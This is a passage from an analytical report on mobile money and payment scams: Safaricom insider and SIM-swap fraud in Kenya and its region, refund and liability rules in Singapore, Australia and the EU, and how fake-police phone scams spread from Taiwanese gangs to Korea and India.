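Safaricom measures agent fraud best when the company itself is the victim. Because commissions depend on the number and size of transactions, an agent can earn more by splitting one deposit into several. The company recovered KSh 953 million ($7.3 million) of inflated commissions in the year to March 2026. The year before, it found KSh 1.7 billion ($13 million) of inflated deposits, according to People Daily's *Safaricom fires 113 staff amid strengthened governance and ethics measures*. The lower figure does not show an improvement, because it counts commissions, which are much smaller than the deposits they are paid on.

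Safaricom trained 972 agents in identity checks and ethics in the year to March 2026, equal to about 0.4% of the total number of agents it had two years earlier. The rest have to learn from the 37 broadcast messages it sent.

### Staff who sell access

Employees who can look up customers' details or replace SIMs can sell that help to scammers. Safaricom dismissed 118 people in fraud cases in the year to March 2026, up from 113 the year before, and reported 14 cases to the police, up from seven. It didn't publish the employees' departments or what each had done.

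Safaricom has been dismissing employees for fraud for years. Business Today's *Safaricom sacks 52 employees over M-Pesa fraud* covers the year to March 2017 and reports 36 dismissals the year before. The headline overstated the case, since the offences listed in the article were misappropriation, false expense claims and corruption, none of them specific to M-Pesa. TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* (2025) explains that "misappropriation" can mean inflating overtime or manipulating loyalty points. Dismissal figures are therefore a poor guide to how many employees help scammers.

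Case counts by type are more useful. The figures up to 2023 come from Safaricom's *2023 Sustainable Business Report* (2023), and the later ones come from allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025), a story by the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM.

| Investigations, year to March | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM swap | 6 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 47 |
| Breach of policy or procedure | 3 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 92 | 57 |

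The widely quoted claim that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya grew by 327% comes from the rise from 11 to 47. But these figures almost certainly count investigations of Safaricom's own staff. The two types make up 104 of the 113 cases investigated in the year to March 2025, and all 113 ended in dismissal. A gang that swapped a thousand SIMs through one bribed employee would probably be counted as a single case.

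It is also unclear whether insider fraud grew that year. SIM-swap cases rose by 36, while breaches of procedure, mostly unauthorised access to data, fell by 35. Employees may have moved from selling customers' details to selling replacement SIMs, or Safaricom may have started to classify similar cases differently.

### How much money goes missing

INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) makes a much larger claim out of those investigations. It states that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya rose by 327% in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIMs issued and about $3.8 million taken from mobile wallets. It cites the Capital FM story for all of this, but allAfrica's copy of that story contains neither the 123,000 nor the $3.8 million figure.

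The 123,000 is also hard to reconcile with Safaricom's claim, in the same story, that only 40 in every 750,000 transactions were malicious SIM swaps. If "transactions" means SIM replacements, 123,000 fraudulent swaps would imply about 2.3 billion replacements in a country of some 55 million people. Perhaps the 123,000 were SIMs registered under false identities, which a gang would use to receive money rather than to take over someone's number. INTERPOL's report elsewhere describes Kenya as "detecting" these SIMs, which fits that reading better. In any case, neither figure is reliable enough to use.

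Another commonly cited figure is the rise in fraud through banks' mobile channels, from KSh 182 million ($1.4 million) in 2023 to KSh 811 million ($6.2 million) in 2024. Khusoko's *Kenya's banking sector faces cybersecurity reckoning as fraud losses quadruple* (2025) takes these figures from the Central Bank of Kenya's stability report. They cover losses that banks reported, not M-Pesa's. Mumanyi's *Cyber fraud reported cases in Kenya* (2025) gives 146 mobile banking cases, an average of about KSh 5.6 million ($43,000) each. An M-Pesa account can hold at most KSh 500,000, so the average case must have involved either a much richer target or many customers at once.

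With so few cases, a handful of large thefts could explain most of the increase. Losses also rose in other channels, including card fraud, which went from KSh 15.6 million to KSh 263 million, according to Bett (2025), in *Amounts lost through cyber fraud [Sh m]*. This suggests the problem in 2024 extended beyond phones.

Mobile money fraud cost KSh 1.09 billion ($8.4 million) in 11 months of 2026, and banks lost KSh 1.9 billion in 2025, according to Njaaga's *Banks lose Sh1.9bn to fraud as mobile money scams rise*. Based on M-Pesa's recent volume, the mobile money losses come to a little under KSh 30 per KSh 1 million sent, which is below the rate on UPI and about a quarter of the rate on Faster Payments. As with UPI, the true gap with Britain is probably smaller, because refunds encourage victims there to report fraud.

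Millions of extra small free payments, such as those of KSh 50, also lower M-Pesa's fraud rate per payment, even if the number of frauds stays the same. Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026) reports that small free payments made up 36.8% of transactions in the year to March 2026.

### Who loses and who complains

There is little evidence on victims. Mwanaspoti reports that people born between 1981 and 1996 are the most affected by thefts from mobile accounts, whereas much of the Indian debate focuses on elderly victims. But the younger group also uses these services heavily, so they may not be at greater risk per payment.

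Official cases are a poor guide to ordinary losses. The government's cybercrime committee reviewed 102 reported computer fraud cases from February to July 2026, and mobile money was the payment method or destination in 51 of them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Over 40 million people use M-Pesa in a month, so these cases must be a tiny fraction of the fraud that occurred. Someone who has lost KSh 1,000 may reasonably decide not to spend a day at the police station reporting it.

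Household surveys reach people who never complained. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action surveyed Kenyan users of digital finance by phone and reported in 2021 that attempted scams were common and losses much rarer. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to harm. The gap makes sense if scammers send messages in bulk and most people ignore them. Surveys miss some victims too, since people can be embarrassed that they were fooled, or may not know that an agent overcharged them.

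### What Safaricom has changed

The most promising change is that software, rather than an agent, decides whether to replace a SIM. Safaricom's Single View platform first runs 18 automatic checks, including roaming status, device activity and the location's history of fraud. Persuading or bribing an agent is therefore no longer enough to get a swap approved, though an insider who can change or override the rules is still a danger. Safaricom credits the platform with a 65% fall in fraudulent swaps, but doesn't give the numbers before and after.

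Safaricom offers banks a check that shows when a customer's SIM was last replaced. If it was replaced two hours ago, for example, the bank can hold a large transfer or call the customer on another number. This would have been useful in Mwanzo's case, where the money started in a bank. Banks get a free monthly quota of checks and pay for any beyond it, so a bank that wants to save money might check only large transfers, or stop checking when the quota runs out. It seems odd to ration the checks, given that Safaricom's own procedures issue the fraudulent SIMs.

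The check also protects only banks that act on it, and only against SIM swaps, so it doesn't help when the victim makes the payment. It doesn't cover balances held in M-Pesa itself, which Safaricom has to protect by other means.

Number masking hides part of a customer's details from the other party to a payment. Safaricom finished extending it to payments between individuals in the year to March 2026, covering more than 40 million customers. Masking should make it harder for scammers to collect names and numbers from receipts, but its effect has not yet been measured. It also makes it harder for someone who gets a call about money "sent by mistake" to compare the caller's number with the one on the payment message.

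In 2022 Kenya's regulator ordered operators to re-register customers whose SIM records were incomplete. An amendment to the cybercrime law, passed in October 2025, made taking over someone else's SIM a specific offence, punishable by up to two years in prison. Registration makes anonymous SIMs harder to get, but it doesn't stop mules from renting out properly registered lines.

Safaricom reported that new detection models cut fraud by 87% in the year to March 2025. For the following year, it reported an 82% reduction in fraud incidents, against a target of 90%. The baseline for these percentages is unclear. If each were measured against the year before, fraud would have fallen by nearly 98% in two years, which no other Kenyan figures support. The percentages probably compare each year with a fixed earlier level, in which case fraud may have risen slightly between the two reports.

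### When nobody has to refund

Safaricom recovered 46% of reported fraud losses in the year to March 2026, a far higher rate than banks achieve in Brazil or Britain. The rate is plausible because Safaricom holds both the victim's and the thief's account and can freeze a balance without asking another institution. But it excludes unreported losses, and it isn't clear how much of the money was customers' rather than Safaricom's own.

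Otherwise, the customer usually bears the loss. Kenya has no equivalent of Britain's reimbursement requirement, and M-Pesa's terms make customers responsible for payments made with their PIN. This is harsh on SIM-swap victims, who may have done nothing wrong, since Safaricom issued the replacement SIM. Safaricom has a reputational reason to stop fraudulent swaps, but not the direct financial one that British receiving banks now have.

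Two things could change this. The businessman Abdi Zeila filed a class action against Safaricom and the telecoms regulator, the Communications Authority, and other victims want to use it to hold the company liable. In September 2025, the Central Bank was planning compensation guidelines for electronic money and digital wallets. SIM swaps would be the obvious place for those rules to start, because Safaricom controls the step that fails. Rules for the forged-text scam would be harder to design, since small payments between strangers are common and anyone could claim to have been tricked.

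### Tanzania, Uganda and DR Congo

The same weaknesses exist in neighbouring countries, though the evidence is patchy. INTERPOL surveyed police forces in 49 African countries, and 97% of the 36 that answered reported mobile money fraud. Banks could spot suspicious transactions but often needed a court order to freeze an account or block a SIM swap. That could take weeks or months, long after an agent had paid out the cash.

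Tanzania is the main example of apparent improvement. INTERPOL credits a 19% fall in fraud attempts to stricter SIM registration, but the headline of the Tanzanian newspaper article it cites credits better awareness and reporting. Without a comparison country, there is no way to know which mattered.

Uganda's best-known case looks more like the attacks on Brazil's technology suppliers than a scam on customers. Attackers broke into Pegasus Technologies, a company that connects banks to mobile wallets, and used more than 2,000 SIM cards to steal UGX 11 billion (about $3 million). *Mobile Finance Has Become Kenya's Biggest Cybercrime Target* (Ngugi, 2026) reports a security company's view that automation let a small group work on this scale. The theft took place in October 2020, so generative AI was not involved.

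In the **Democratic Republic of Congo**, almost anyone can replace a SIM. The Institute for Security Studies' *Weak enforcement measures exacerbate SIM swapping in the DRC* describes street vendors in the city of Goma who replace SIMs for 3,000 Congolese francs, roughly a dollar. The fraudster claims that thieves took both the phone and the identity papers, and the vendor accepts the story. Fraudsters avoid established dealers, who ask for identification.

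SIM swaps became more dangerous in eastern Congo in early 2025, when M23 rebels captured Goma and Bukavu and the banks closed, leaving people dependent on mobile money. Thieves often use the stolen number to open the victim's WhatsApp account and ask friends for loans, as Brazilian criminals do. One victim's friend in Kenya nearly paid three months of invented rent arrears, but had no money in his mobile account. Only the WhatsApp part of the scam requires a smartphone.

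In Congo, GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, lost $1.2 million in 2022 when staff colluded with fraudsters in a SIM-swapping scheme. More than 1,700 families went without the money. The government has since required fingerprints and photographs for new and replacement SIMs, but many service centres in Goma lack the equipment to take them.

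## Singapore, Australia and the European Union: other rules on who bears the loss

Singapore, Australia and the European Union have rules that fall somewhere between Britain's compulsory refunds and Kenya's lack of them. Singapore and Australia make firms pay when they fail in set duties. The EU will make banks refund one kind of APP fraud, in which the scammer poses as the victim's own bank. All three also put duties on companies that never hold the money, such as phone companies. (The dollar values below use rounded rates of S$1.3 and A$1.5 to the dollar.)

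### Singapore: the bank pays first, then the phone company

In late 2021 scammers sent text messages that appeared to come from OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. About 800 customers lost a combined S$13.7 million ($10.5 million), according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023). OCBC refunded them voluntarily. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates phone companies, then spent nearly three years writing rules for such cases. Their Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024.

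The framework covers one pattern of fraud. A scammer poses as a legitimate organisation in a digital message, the victim enters login details on a fake website, and the scammer uses them to make a payment the victim never agreed to. Banks and e-wallet firms have five duties:

- After someone activates a digital security token (the app feature that approves payments), wait 12 hours before allowing high-risk actions.
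- Alert the customer immediately when someone activates a token or takes a high-risk action.
- Alert the customer immediately to outgoing payments.
- Offer a 24-hour reporting channel and a kill switch.
- Watch for accounts that are emptying quickly. If more than half the money leaves an account of S$50,000 ($38,000) or more within a day, the bank must hold the payment for 24 hours or until the customer confirms it.

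The law firm Reed Smith (2024) notes that the regulators added the last duty after consulting the public. Phone companies must block texts that carry a sender's name unless they come from authorised distributors, and must filter out texts that contain known phishing links.

Suppose a scammer uses a stolen login to take S$10,000. If the bank failed in any of its duties, for example by letting him activate a token and pay himself an hour later, it bears the whole loss, even if the phone company also failed. If the bank met all its duties but the phone company delivered a text it should have blocked, the phone company bears the loss. If both met their duties, the victim bears it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), another law firm's note, calls this order a "waterfall".

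The framework leaves out most scams. According to the consultancy Deloitte, it does not cover malware, scams that happen offline, or any payment the victim makes. Victims made the transfer themselves in about 82% of the scam cases that Singapore's police recorded in 2024.

For those victims, Singapore relies on stopping the payment. Since 1 July 2025, the Protection from Scams Act has let police order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. The order can block transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing for 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The customer can still get money for living expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. Officers are meant to use the power only after persuasion has failed.

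Victims following a scammer's instructions could have waived the delay proposed in India, but they cannot waive a police order. The drawback is that the state can stop competent adults from spending their own money because it thinks they are wrong about whom to trust. The power also works only if a relative or the bank notices in time and calls the police, so it is more useful against scams that last for weeks than against those that end within an hour.

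### Australia: duties and fines, with no general right to a refund

The financial regulator ASIC found in 2023 that customers of Australia's four largest banks had borne 96% of their scam losses. The government nevertheless rejected a British-style refund rule, and Australian banks argued that guaranteed refunds would attract scammers.

Parliament instead passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires firms in chosen industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and to have proper governance for doing so. A code for each industry will set out the details. Regulators can seek penalties of up to A$50 million ($33 million) per breach, and victims can sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

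Banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms came under the framework on 23 May 2026, but most of their duties start only on 31 March 2027. On 28 May, the Australian Treasury (2026) announced the designation and published draft codes for comment until 25 June. Since 1 September 2026, firms have had to belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free disputes service. As of December 2026, however, a bank that ignores an obvious scam is not yet in breach of its main duties under the framework.

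The Treasury's plans of November 2025 left out dating apps and online marketplaces, as the Global Anti-Scam Alliance notes in its *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*. These platforms are obvious places to find romance scams and fake sellers.

A victim will complain first to a firm involved and then, if unsatisfied, to AFCA. The firm owes compensation if it breached its duties and the breach contributed to the loss. Proving this could take a long investigation involving two banks, a phone company and a platform, each with a reason to blame the others. The Treasury has therefore proposed automatic compensation for verified losses below A$3,000 ($2,000), according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

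If the government adopts this, Australia will have something close to the British rule for small scams and a fault-based rule for large ones. Most purchase scams would probably fall below the limit. A victim who lost A$2,900 could be better off than one who lost A$3,100, much as can happen around the ₹50,000 limit in India's compensation scheme.

### The European Union: refunds when the scammer poses as the bank

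The EU's Payment Services Regulation is almost law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in November 2025. The Council adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be about November 2028 if it is published in January 2027.

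Article 59 of the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), contains the main new refund right. A bank must refund a consumer in full if three things are true:

1. A scammer pretended to be the consumer's own bank.
2. The scammer used channels that people associate with that bank, such as its phone number, email address, website or a copy of its app.
3. The consumer told the bank without undue delay and reported the fraud to the police.

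The bank has 15 business days after receiving the police report to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it proves that the consumer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Refunds have no cap like Britain's £85,000, and the receiving bank does not automatically pay half.

The refund right excludes people who paid a fake police officer, courier, relative or investment adviser. The Council argues that refunding every fraud would cost banks too much and might make customers less careful. So far there is little sign that Britain's rule has made customers less careful.

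Victims not covered by Article 59 have another route, which may matter more. A bank must suspend a payment when it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, and if it doesn't, the customer bears no loss. An unusual payment is not enough on its own to justify suspicion. The receiving bank must send money back when the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". Both banks must also monitor payments, and the sending bank owes a refund if it cannot show that both did. Later victims of a mule account will therefore have a much stronger claim than the first, provided the earlier victims reported it and the banks shared what they knew.

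For unauthorised payments, the new regulation is worse for customers than current law in one respect. Under current law, a bank that suspects gross negligence must still refund the customer first, and can then try to recover the money by proving it, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (October 2026). The case concerned a Polish woman who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login, and he took about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. Under the new regulation, a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence may investigate for up to 15 business days before it decides whether to pay, so more victims will probably be without the money while they fight for a refund.

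If a platform or web host knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it quickly, it must repay any bank that has to refund a customer for a fraud the content led to. Banks must report fraudulent content they learn about, and each report makes it harder for the platform to claim it didn't know about the content if another customer is defrauded.

However, platforms owe this money only for unauthorised payments and for impersonation of the victim's bank. Social media adverts lead mostly to fake shops and fake investments, which Article 59 doesn't cover, so a platform that keeps running an advert for a fake shop will owe banks nothing under it. The rule is more likely to affect adverts or hosted pages that lead to copies of bank websites.

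The largest platforms and search engines must also check that anyone advertising financial services has a licence, and refuse the advert if they don't. This should make it harder for fake investment funds to advertise, unless they use a real firm's licence number. Phone companies must act against forged caller numbers, but the regulation gives banks no matching right to recover refunds from them.

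### Who pays for a fake shop?

A woman sees a social media advert for a discounted electric bike and sends €5,000 by bank transfer to a shop that does not exist. The table shows who bears her loss, and who would bear it if she had sent the money to a caller posing as her bank. It assumes that both accounts are in the same country but at different banks, and that nobody recovers the money.

| | Fake shop | Caller posing as her bank |
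|---|---|---|
| Britain | The two banks, half each, apart from an excess of up to £100 | The same |
| Singapore | The victim | The victim |
| Australia, from 31 March 2027 | Any bank or platform whose breach contributed; otherwise the victim | Any bank or phone company whose breach contributed; otherwise the victim |
| EU, from about November 2028 | The victim, unless a bank's fraud checks failed | Her bank, unless she was grossly negligent |

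Singapore's framework doesn't apply in either case because she made the payment herself. It would apply if the fake shop had copied a real retailer's website and used the copy to steal her banking login.

In Australia, €5,000 is well above the proposed limit for automatic compensation, so she would need to show that someone broke a duty. Her best argument would be that other people had already reported the advert or the account. She would struggle to find this out on her own, so her case would depend heavily on what AFCA requires firms to disclose.

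In the EU, her bank would owe her a refund if it had good reason to suspect the shop's account and sent the money anyway, or if it had skipped the required name check. Otherwise, she could try suing the platform for breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, but few people would do that over €5,000. The licence check on advertisers wouldn't have helped because the shop sold bikes, not investments.

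### What has happened to losses

Only Singapore's framework has been running long enough to compare losses before and after it began. In its first six months, the first half of 2025, police recorded S$456 million ($350 million) in scam losses, about 13% less than a year earlier, and 26% fewer cases.

The framework probably explains little of the fall. Phishing accounted for only about S$59 million of the S$1.1 billion ($850 million) lost in 2024, so even ending it would have cut losses by about 5%. A few large cases can also change the total substantially, as one victim lost S$125 million in cryptocurrency that year. The government had also launched a scam helpline and expanded its ScamShield app in 2024. The police power to restrict accounts can't explain the fall, because that power took effect the day after the six months ended.

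There is better evidence for an earlier Singaporean measure. In January 2023 IMDA required organisations to register the names they send texts under. Scam text cases fell by 70% in three months, according to IMDA (2023). The registry probably caused much of this, given the timing and size of the fall. But total scam losses in Singapore barely changed that year and then rose by about 70% in 2024, so scammers seem to have found other ways to reach people.

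Australia's reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion ($2.1 billion) in 2022 to A$2.0 billion ($1.3 billion) in 2024, before Parliament had passed the framework. During those years the government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre, ASIC took down fake investment websites and banks agreed to voluntary measures. The fall of about a third without compulsory refunds is evidence against the view that only refunds motivate banks. The Australian total includes scams paid by any method, so it can't be compared directly with Britain's.

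The EU's rule has not yet taken effect. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank counted €3.5 billion of payment fraud in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of losses on bank transfers in 2024, largely because they had approved the payments themselves.

### Should banks pay alone?

The best argument for making banks alone liable is that victims can use such a rule. A victim knows which bank she has an account with, but not whether a phone company filtered its texts properly or a platform ignored ten complaints about an advert. When refunds depend on fault, someone has to establish these facts before she gets anything, and for small losses the investigation can cost more than the claim. It is hard to see another reason for Australia's plan to skip the investigation for losses below A$3,000.

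Liability regardless of fault also gives banks a reason to find out which measures prevent scams. A Singaporean bank that meets its five duties owes nothing under the framework, so the framework gives it no reason to look for other measures. In Britain, the receiving banks with the worst fraud rates improved most after they became liable for refunds.

The best argument for spreading liability is that banks can't take some of the most useful measures against scams. No bank could have set up Singapore's registry of text senders. A platform can see that one advertiser has shown the same fake shop to 100,000 people, while the victim's bank sees a single payment that looks like any other purchase. By then, a buyer who wants a bike at 60% off may ignore the bank's warning.

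Platforms also earn money from scam adverts. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents estimating that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, came from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, a rule that charges only banks leaves Meta with a financial reason to be slow to remove the adverts. Regulators can fine platforms instead. *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the European Commission had accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. But such cases take years, whereas platforms that had to cover refunds would be billed every month.

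Spreading liability has drawbacks too. Firms will spend money arguing about who was at fault, and a platform that fears large bills may reject honest small advertisers because checking them is expensive. If many firms share the losses, each could also have too little at stake to act.

These arguments are partly compatible, because the firm that refunds the victim doesn't have to be the one that finally bears the loss. Her bank could refund her quickly and then recover part of the money from a platform that had ignored warnings. That would keep the simplicity of the British rule and give platforms a reason to act. Britain requires broad refunds but doesn't provide for this recovery from platforms. The EU will provide for it, but will require refunds in fewer cases.

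EU countries may offer more generous refunds, but the regulation ties this option to bank impersonation and failed name checks, so it is unclear whether a member country could copy Britain's refund rules. The Commission must review the platform rules within five years of the regulation's entry into force and the scope of Article 59 within seven. If it waits for those deadlines, people who pay fake shops may not see a proposal to cover them until 2034.

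## The fake-police call: one scam followed across countries

The EU's new refund right will cover victims of callers who pose as their bank, but not victims of callers who pose as police officers. Criminals often combine the two impersonations in one call. *Scams in modern societies* (2020) describes the mainland Chinese version. A "bank employee" phones to say that detectives are investigating the customer's account for money laundering, then offers to connect the customer to the officer in charge. The customer's phone displays a real police station's number. The "officer" mentions ten years in prison, sends a link to an arrest warrant in the customer's name, and says that a large transfer to a designated account will prevent the arrest.

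Versions of this call have reached people in Taiwan, mainland China, South Korea, India and Britain. Police have arrested thousands of those involved, often far from home, and these arrests provide evidence of how the scam spread. A link between two countries is documented if police or prosecutors have tied the same people, tools or money to both, and inferred if the only evidence is similar timing or a similar story. Many of the documented links are still police allegations that have not led to convictions.

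### Taiwan's gangs and the signal from Kinmen

Taiwanese gangs started in about 1999 with letters announcing fake prizes, according to *執行「防制詐騙集團詐財作為」策略作為* (劉, 2006), an article by Liu, the telecom police's deputy commander. They moved on to texts and calls about unpaid bills or tax refunds, which sent people to a cash machine. By 2006, callers were posing as prosecutors or police officers and telling people to move their savings to a "safe account". The article is one of the earliest dated descriptions of the full scam, though it may be older.

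More than 80% of the gangs were on the coast of mainland China. The Taiwanese island of Kinmen is a few kilometres from the Chinese port of Xiamen, and its mobile masts covered the city. A caller in Xiamen with a Taiwanese SIM card, registered in someone else's name, could ring Taiwan at domestic rates while out of reach of Taiwan's police.

In October 2004 the telecom police began test-dialling about 2,000 new numbers a day that had appeared on Kinmen's masts, and at first had 500 to 600 of them disconnected each day. In April 2005 they made phone companies cut the masts' range. Weekly reports to the fraud hotline fell by about a fifth, from 8,059 in late March to 6,399 in mid-May.

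The gangs adapted by moving from one phone route to another, a form of displacement in which the victims and the story stayed the same. Some put up directional antennas in Xiamen to catch what remained of the signal. Others switched to internet calls, which they fed into the Taiwanese network through devices loaded with local SIM cards. By 2006 this was their most common method, and some gangs also forged the number on the victim's screen.

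### Why the crews went abroad

Taiwan also made it harder to open bank accounts and limited cash machine transfers to NT$30,000 (about $900) a day. Fraud arrests there rose from 3,200 in 2001 to 31,000 in 2009, then fell to 15,000 by 2014, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan's Scam Artists Go Global* (2016). Recorded fraud in mainland China rose from 130,000 cases in 2006 to 320,000 in 2013. The criminologist Susyan Jou concluded that the gangs had moved abroad. The figures fit that explanation, but Taiwan's count arrests while the mainland's count cases, and mainland households were also becoming richer targets.

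Records of the gangs' movements are stronger evidence. Lennon Chang, a criminologist quoted in Monash University's *China blames Taiwan criminals for surge in telephone scams* (2016), said the gangs moved from Taiwan to Xiamen, then to third countries once the Taiwanese and Chinese authorities began to cooperate. Leo Lin, a Taiwanese police attaché, dated the later moves in Diplomatic Courier's *An Emerging Global Security Threat*: South-East Asia by 2011, Kenya and Egypt in 2014, and Europe and Central America from 2016.

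The experts agree on the order of events but not the dates. Chang says phone fraud took hold in Taiwan in the early 1990s, while Taiwan's police date it to the late 1990s. Jou dates the first media report of a cross-Strait case to 2010, more than five years after Taiwan's telecom police started disconnecting phones in Xiamen. Dating the spread from that report would therefore put it years too late.

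Individual gangs have also moved from country to country. One left mainland China after a crackdown in 2010 and worked from Myanmar, Cambodia, Fiji, Sri Lanka and elsewhere until police arrested 482 people, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. Another set up in Cambodia in 2019 and moved to Montenegro, Italy and Turkey the following year, changing country every few months (Taipei Times (2020)). An investigator quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *Going After Telecom Fraudsters* (2017) said gangs chose places such as Kenya and Spain because they were far away and might have no history of hosting phone fraud.

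These crews taught the scam to others. In one Malaysian case, police arrested 65 people from mainland China and 52 from Taiwan. Of 62 suspects brought back from Uganda, only 10 were Taiwanese (China Daily, 2016). Lin wrote that senior members could easily set up the same operation in a new organisation.

A crew can operate in a country without targeting the people who live there. The crews in Kenya were phoning people in mainland China, and the gang that passed through Montenegro stuck to Chinese speakers because of language and culture. M-Pesa was also a poor target for this scam, because its balance limit is far below the life savings a fake-police caller is after.

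### South Korea, Japan and Chinese speakers overseas

In South Korea, the gangs solved the language problem by hiring callers from China's Korean minority, many of them from Liaoning and Shandong provinces, who typically worked for a Taiwanese boss. The scam took off there in late 2006, and police counted about 4,200 cases by July 2007, with losses of 40 billion won (roughly $40 million at the time). In *Taiwan-based telephone fraud groups spreading overseas*, an article for the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, Makino (2007) reported that 60% of those arrested were Chinese or Taiwanese. Korean police had also arrested more than 100 Taiwanese who had come to collect the money.

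The link was still there a decade later, when a gang in Dalian and Qingdao, in the same two provinces, told Koreans that their accounts were involved in crimes and took 2.9 billion won from 58 of them (*"Han Gang-sik Prosecutor" Voice Phishing Gang That Extorted 2.9 Billion Won*, The Asia Business Daily). In 2024 an INTERPOL operation included a joint Korean and Chinese case against a phone fraud syndicate that had taken $1.1 billion from more than 1,900 people, an average of almost $580,000 each (*Robocalls* (2026)). INTERPOL said the syndicate's members had posed as law enforcement officers.

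Phone scams may have developed independently in Japan. They became common there at almost the same time as in Taiwan, and Taiwan's police told Makino that they had no information that the scams had spread from either place to the other. Japan's best-known version also differed, with the caller posing as a relative in trouble.

Gangs could reach more victims without learning another language by calling Chinese speakers in other countries. Focus Taiwan reported in 2017 that a Taichung phone fraud ring had taken about NT$440 million ($15 million) from 119 ethnic Chinese in Singapore and Malaysia. Another Taichung ring posed as China's national anti-fraud squad and threatened Chinese people in Japan with the loss of their passports, according to Taiwan News.

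The Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that prosecutors in Taichung had indicted 18 people who allegedly posed as mainland police to defraud nearly 100 Hong Kongers of NT$30 million ($950,000). The group had fake uniforms and badges and used AI-generated video calls. Victims had to place their assets "under monitoring", an old idea in Taiwanese scams. According to police cited in a warning from Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, *常見詐騙案例犯罪手法及預防方式一覽表* (2010), fraud gangs had invented the term "supervised account".

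Other scammers also threaten people who live abroad. In May 2025 the FBI warned that callers posing as government or immigration officials were threatening students from the Gulf and Jordan with deportation from the United States. No known evidence connects these callers to the Taiwanese rings. Foreign students are an obvious target for this threat, so criminals could easily have thought of it independently.

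### India's digital arrests

In India the caller claims to be from the telecom regulator, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) or an anti-terror squad, and puts the victim under "digital arrest", a procedure that does not exist in Indian law. The caller orders the victim to stay on a video call and talk to nobody else until they have paid. In a case that Ahmedabad police announced in October 2024, a gang watched an elderly man for ten days and obtained ₹79.34 lakh ($88,000) in supposedly refundable fees, according to Rediff's *Taiwanese among 17 held in Gujarat for 'digital arrest' fraud* (2024). The gang's call centres looked like the offices of real investigators.

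The long call helps keep victims away from relatives or bank clerks who could talk them out of paying. Taking someone's savings can take time, because UPI's daily limit forces the gang to use other bank transfers, and victims may first have to cash in deposits. Taiwanese gangs had the same problem without video. In the case behind the 2010 warning, they phoned a woman for two weeks, had her turn her investment funds into cash, and told her that confiding in her family would put them in danger.

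The table uses figures the Indian government gave to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The average is losses divided by cases.

| Period | Cases | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | ₹91 crore ($10 million) | ₹23,000 ($250) |
| 2023 | 60,676 | ₹339 crore ($38 million) | ₹56,000 ($620) |
| 2024 | 123,672 | ₹1,936 crore ($215 million) | ₹1.57 lakh ($1,700) |
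| January–February 2025 | 17,718 | ₹210 crore ($23 million) | ₹1.19 lakh ($1,300) |

The 2022 average is suspiciously low for a scam that empties savings accounts. The figures cover "related cyber crimes" as well as digital arrests, so they probably include many smaller frauds. Even in 2024, the total was only about 8% of losses reported to the national cybercrime portal.

ThePrint later reported Home Ministry data showing that cases fell by 86% in 2025 and losses by 66.4%. An 86% fall from 123,672 would leave about 17,300 cases for the whole year, fewer than the government had already counted by the end of February. The ministry must have changed what it counts, perhaps by dropping the related crimes. Losses probably did fall, since the reported drop is large and the scam was heavily publicized, but the true size of the fall is unclear.

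By September 2026 the CBI had searched 89 sites in 20 states and arrested eight people over three cases worth more than ₹42 crore ($4.7 million), according to *CBI arrests 5 more in digital arrest crackdown* (Singh, 2026). The callers had kept one victim under digital arrest for a month and the other two for three months. The people arrested had allegedly received or moved the money. Ten years earlier, Chang had complained that police arresting members of Taiwanese gangs mostly caught mules and not the leaders.

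India's Supreme Court took up digital arrest scams on its own initiative in October 2025, after an elderly couple wrote to it (Mohanty, *SC issues 13-point directions to fight digital arrest scams*, 2026). In August 2026 it gave the Reserve Bank of India four weeks to write a procedure for dealing with mule accounts. It also ordered the nationwide rollout of systems for returning frozen money and registering police complaints electronically (Open Magazine, *Supreme Court Cracks Down on 'Digital Arrest' Scams*, 2026). By then the government was exploring a law specifically on digital arrest, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026).

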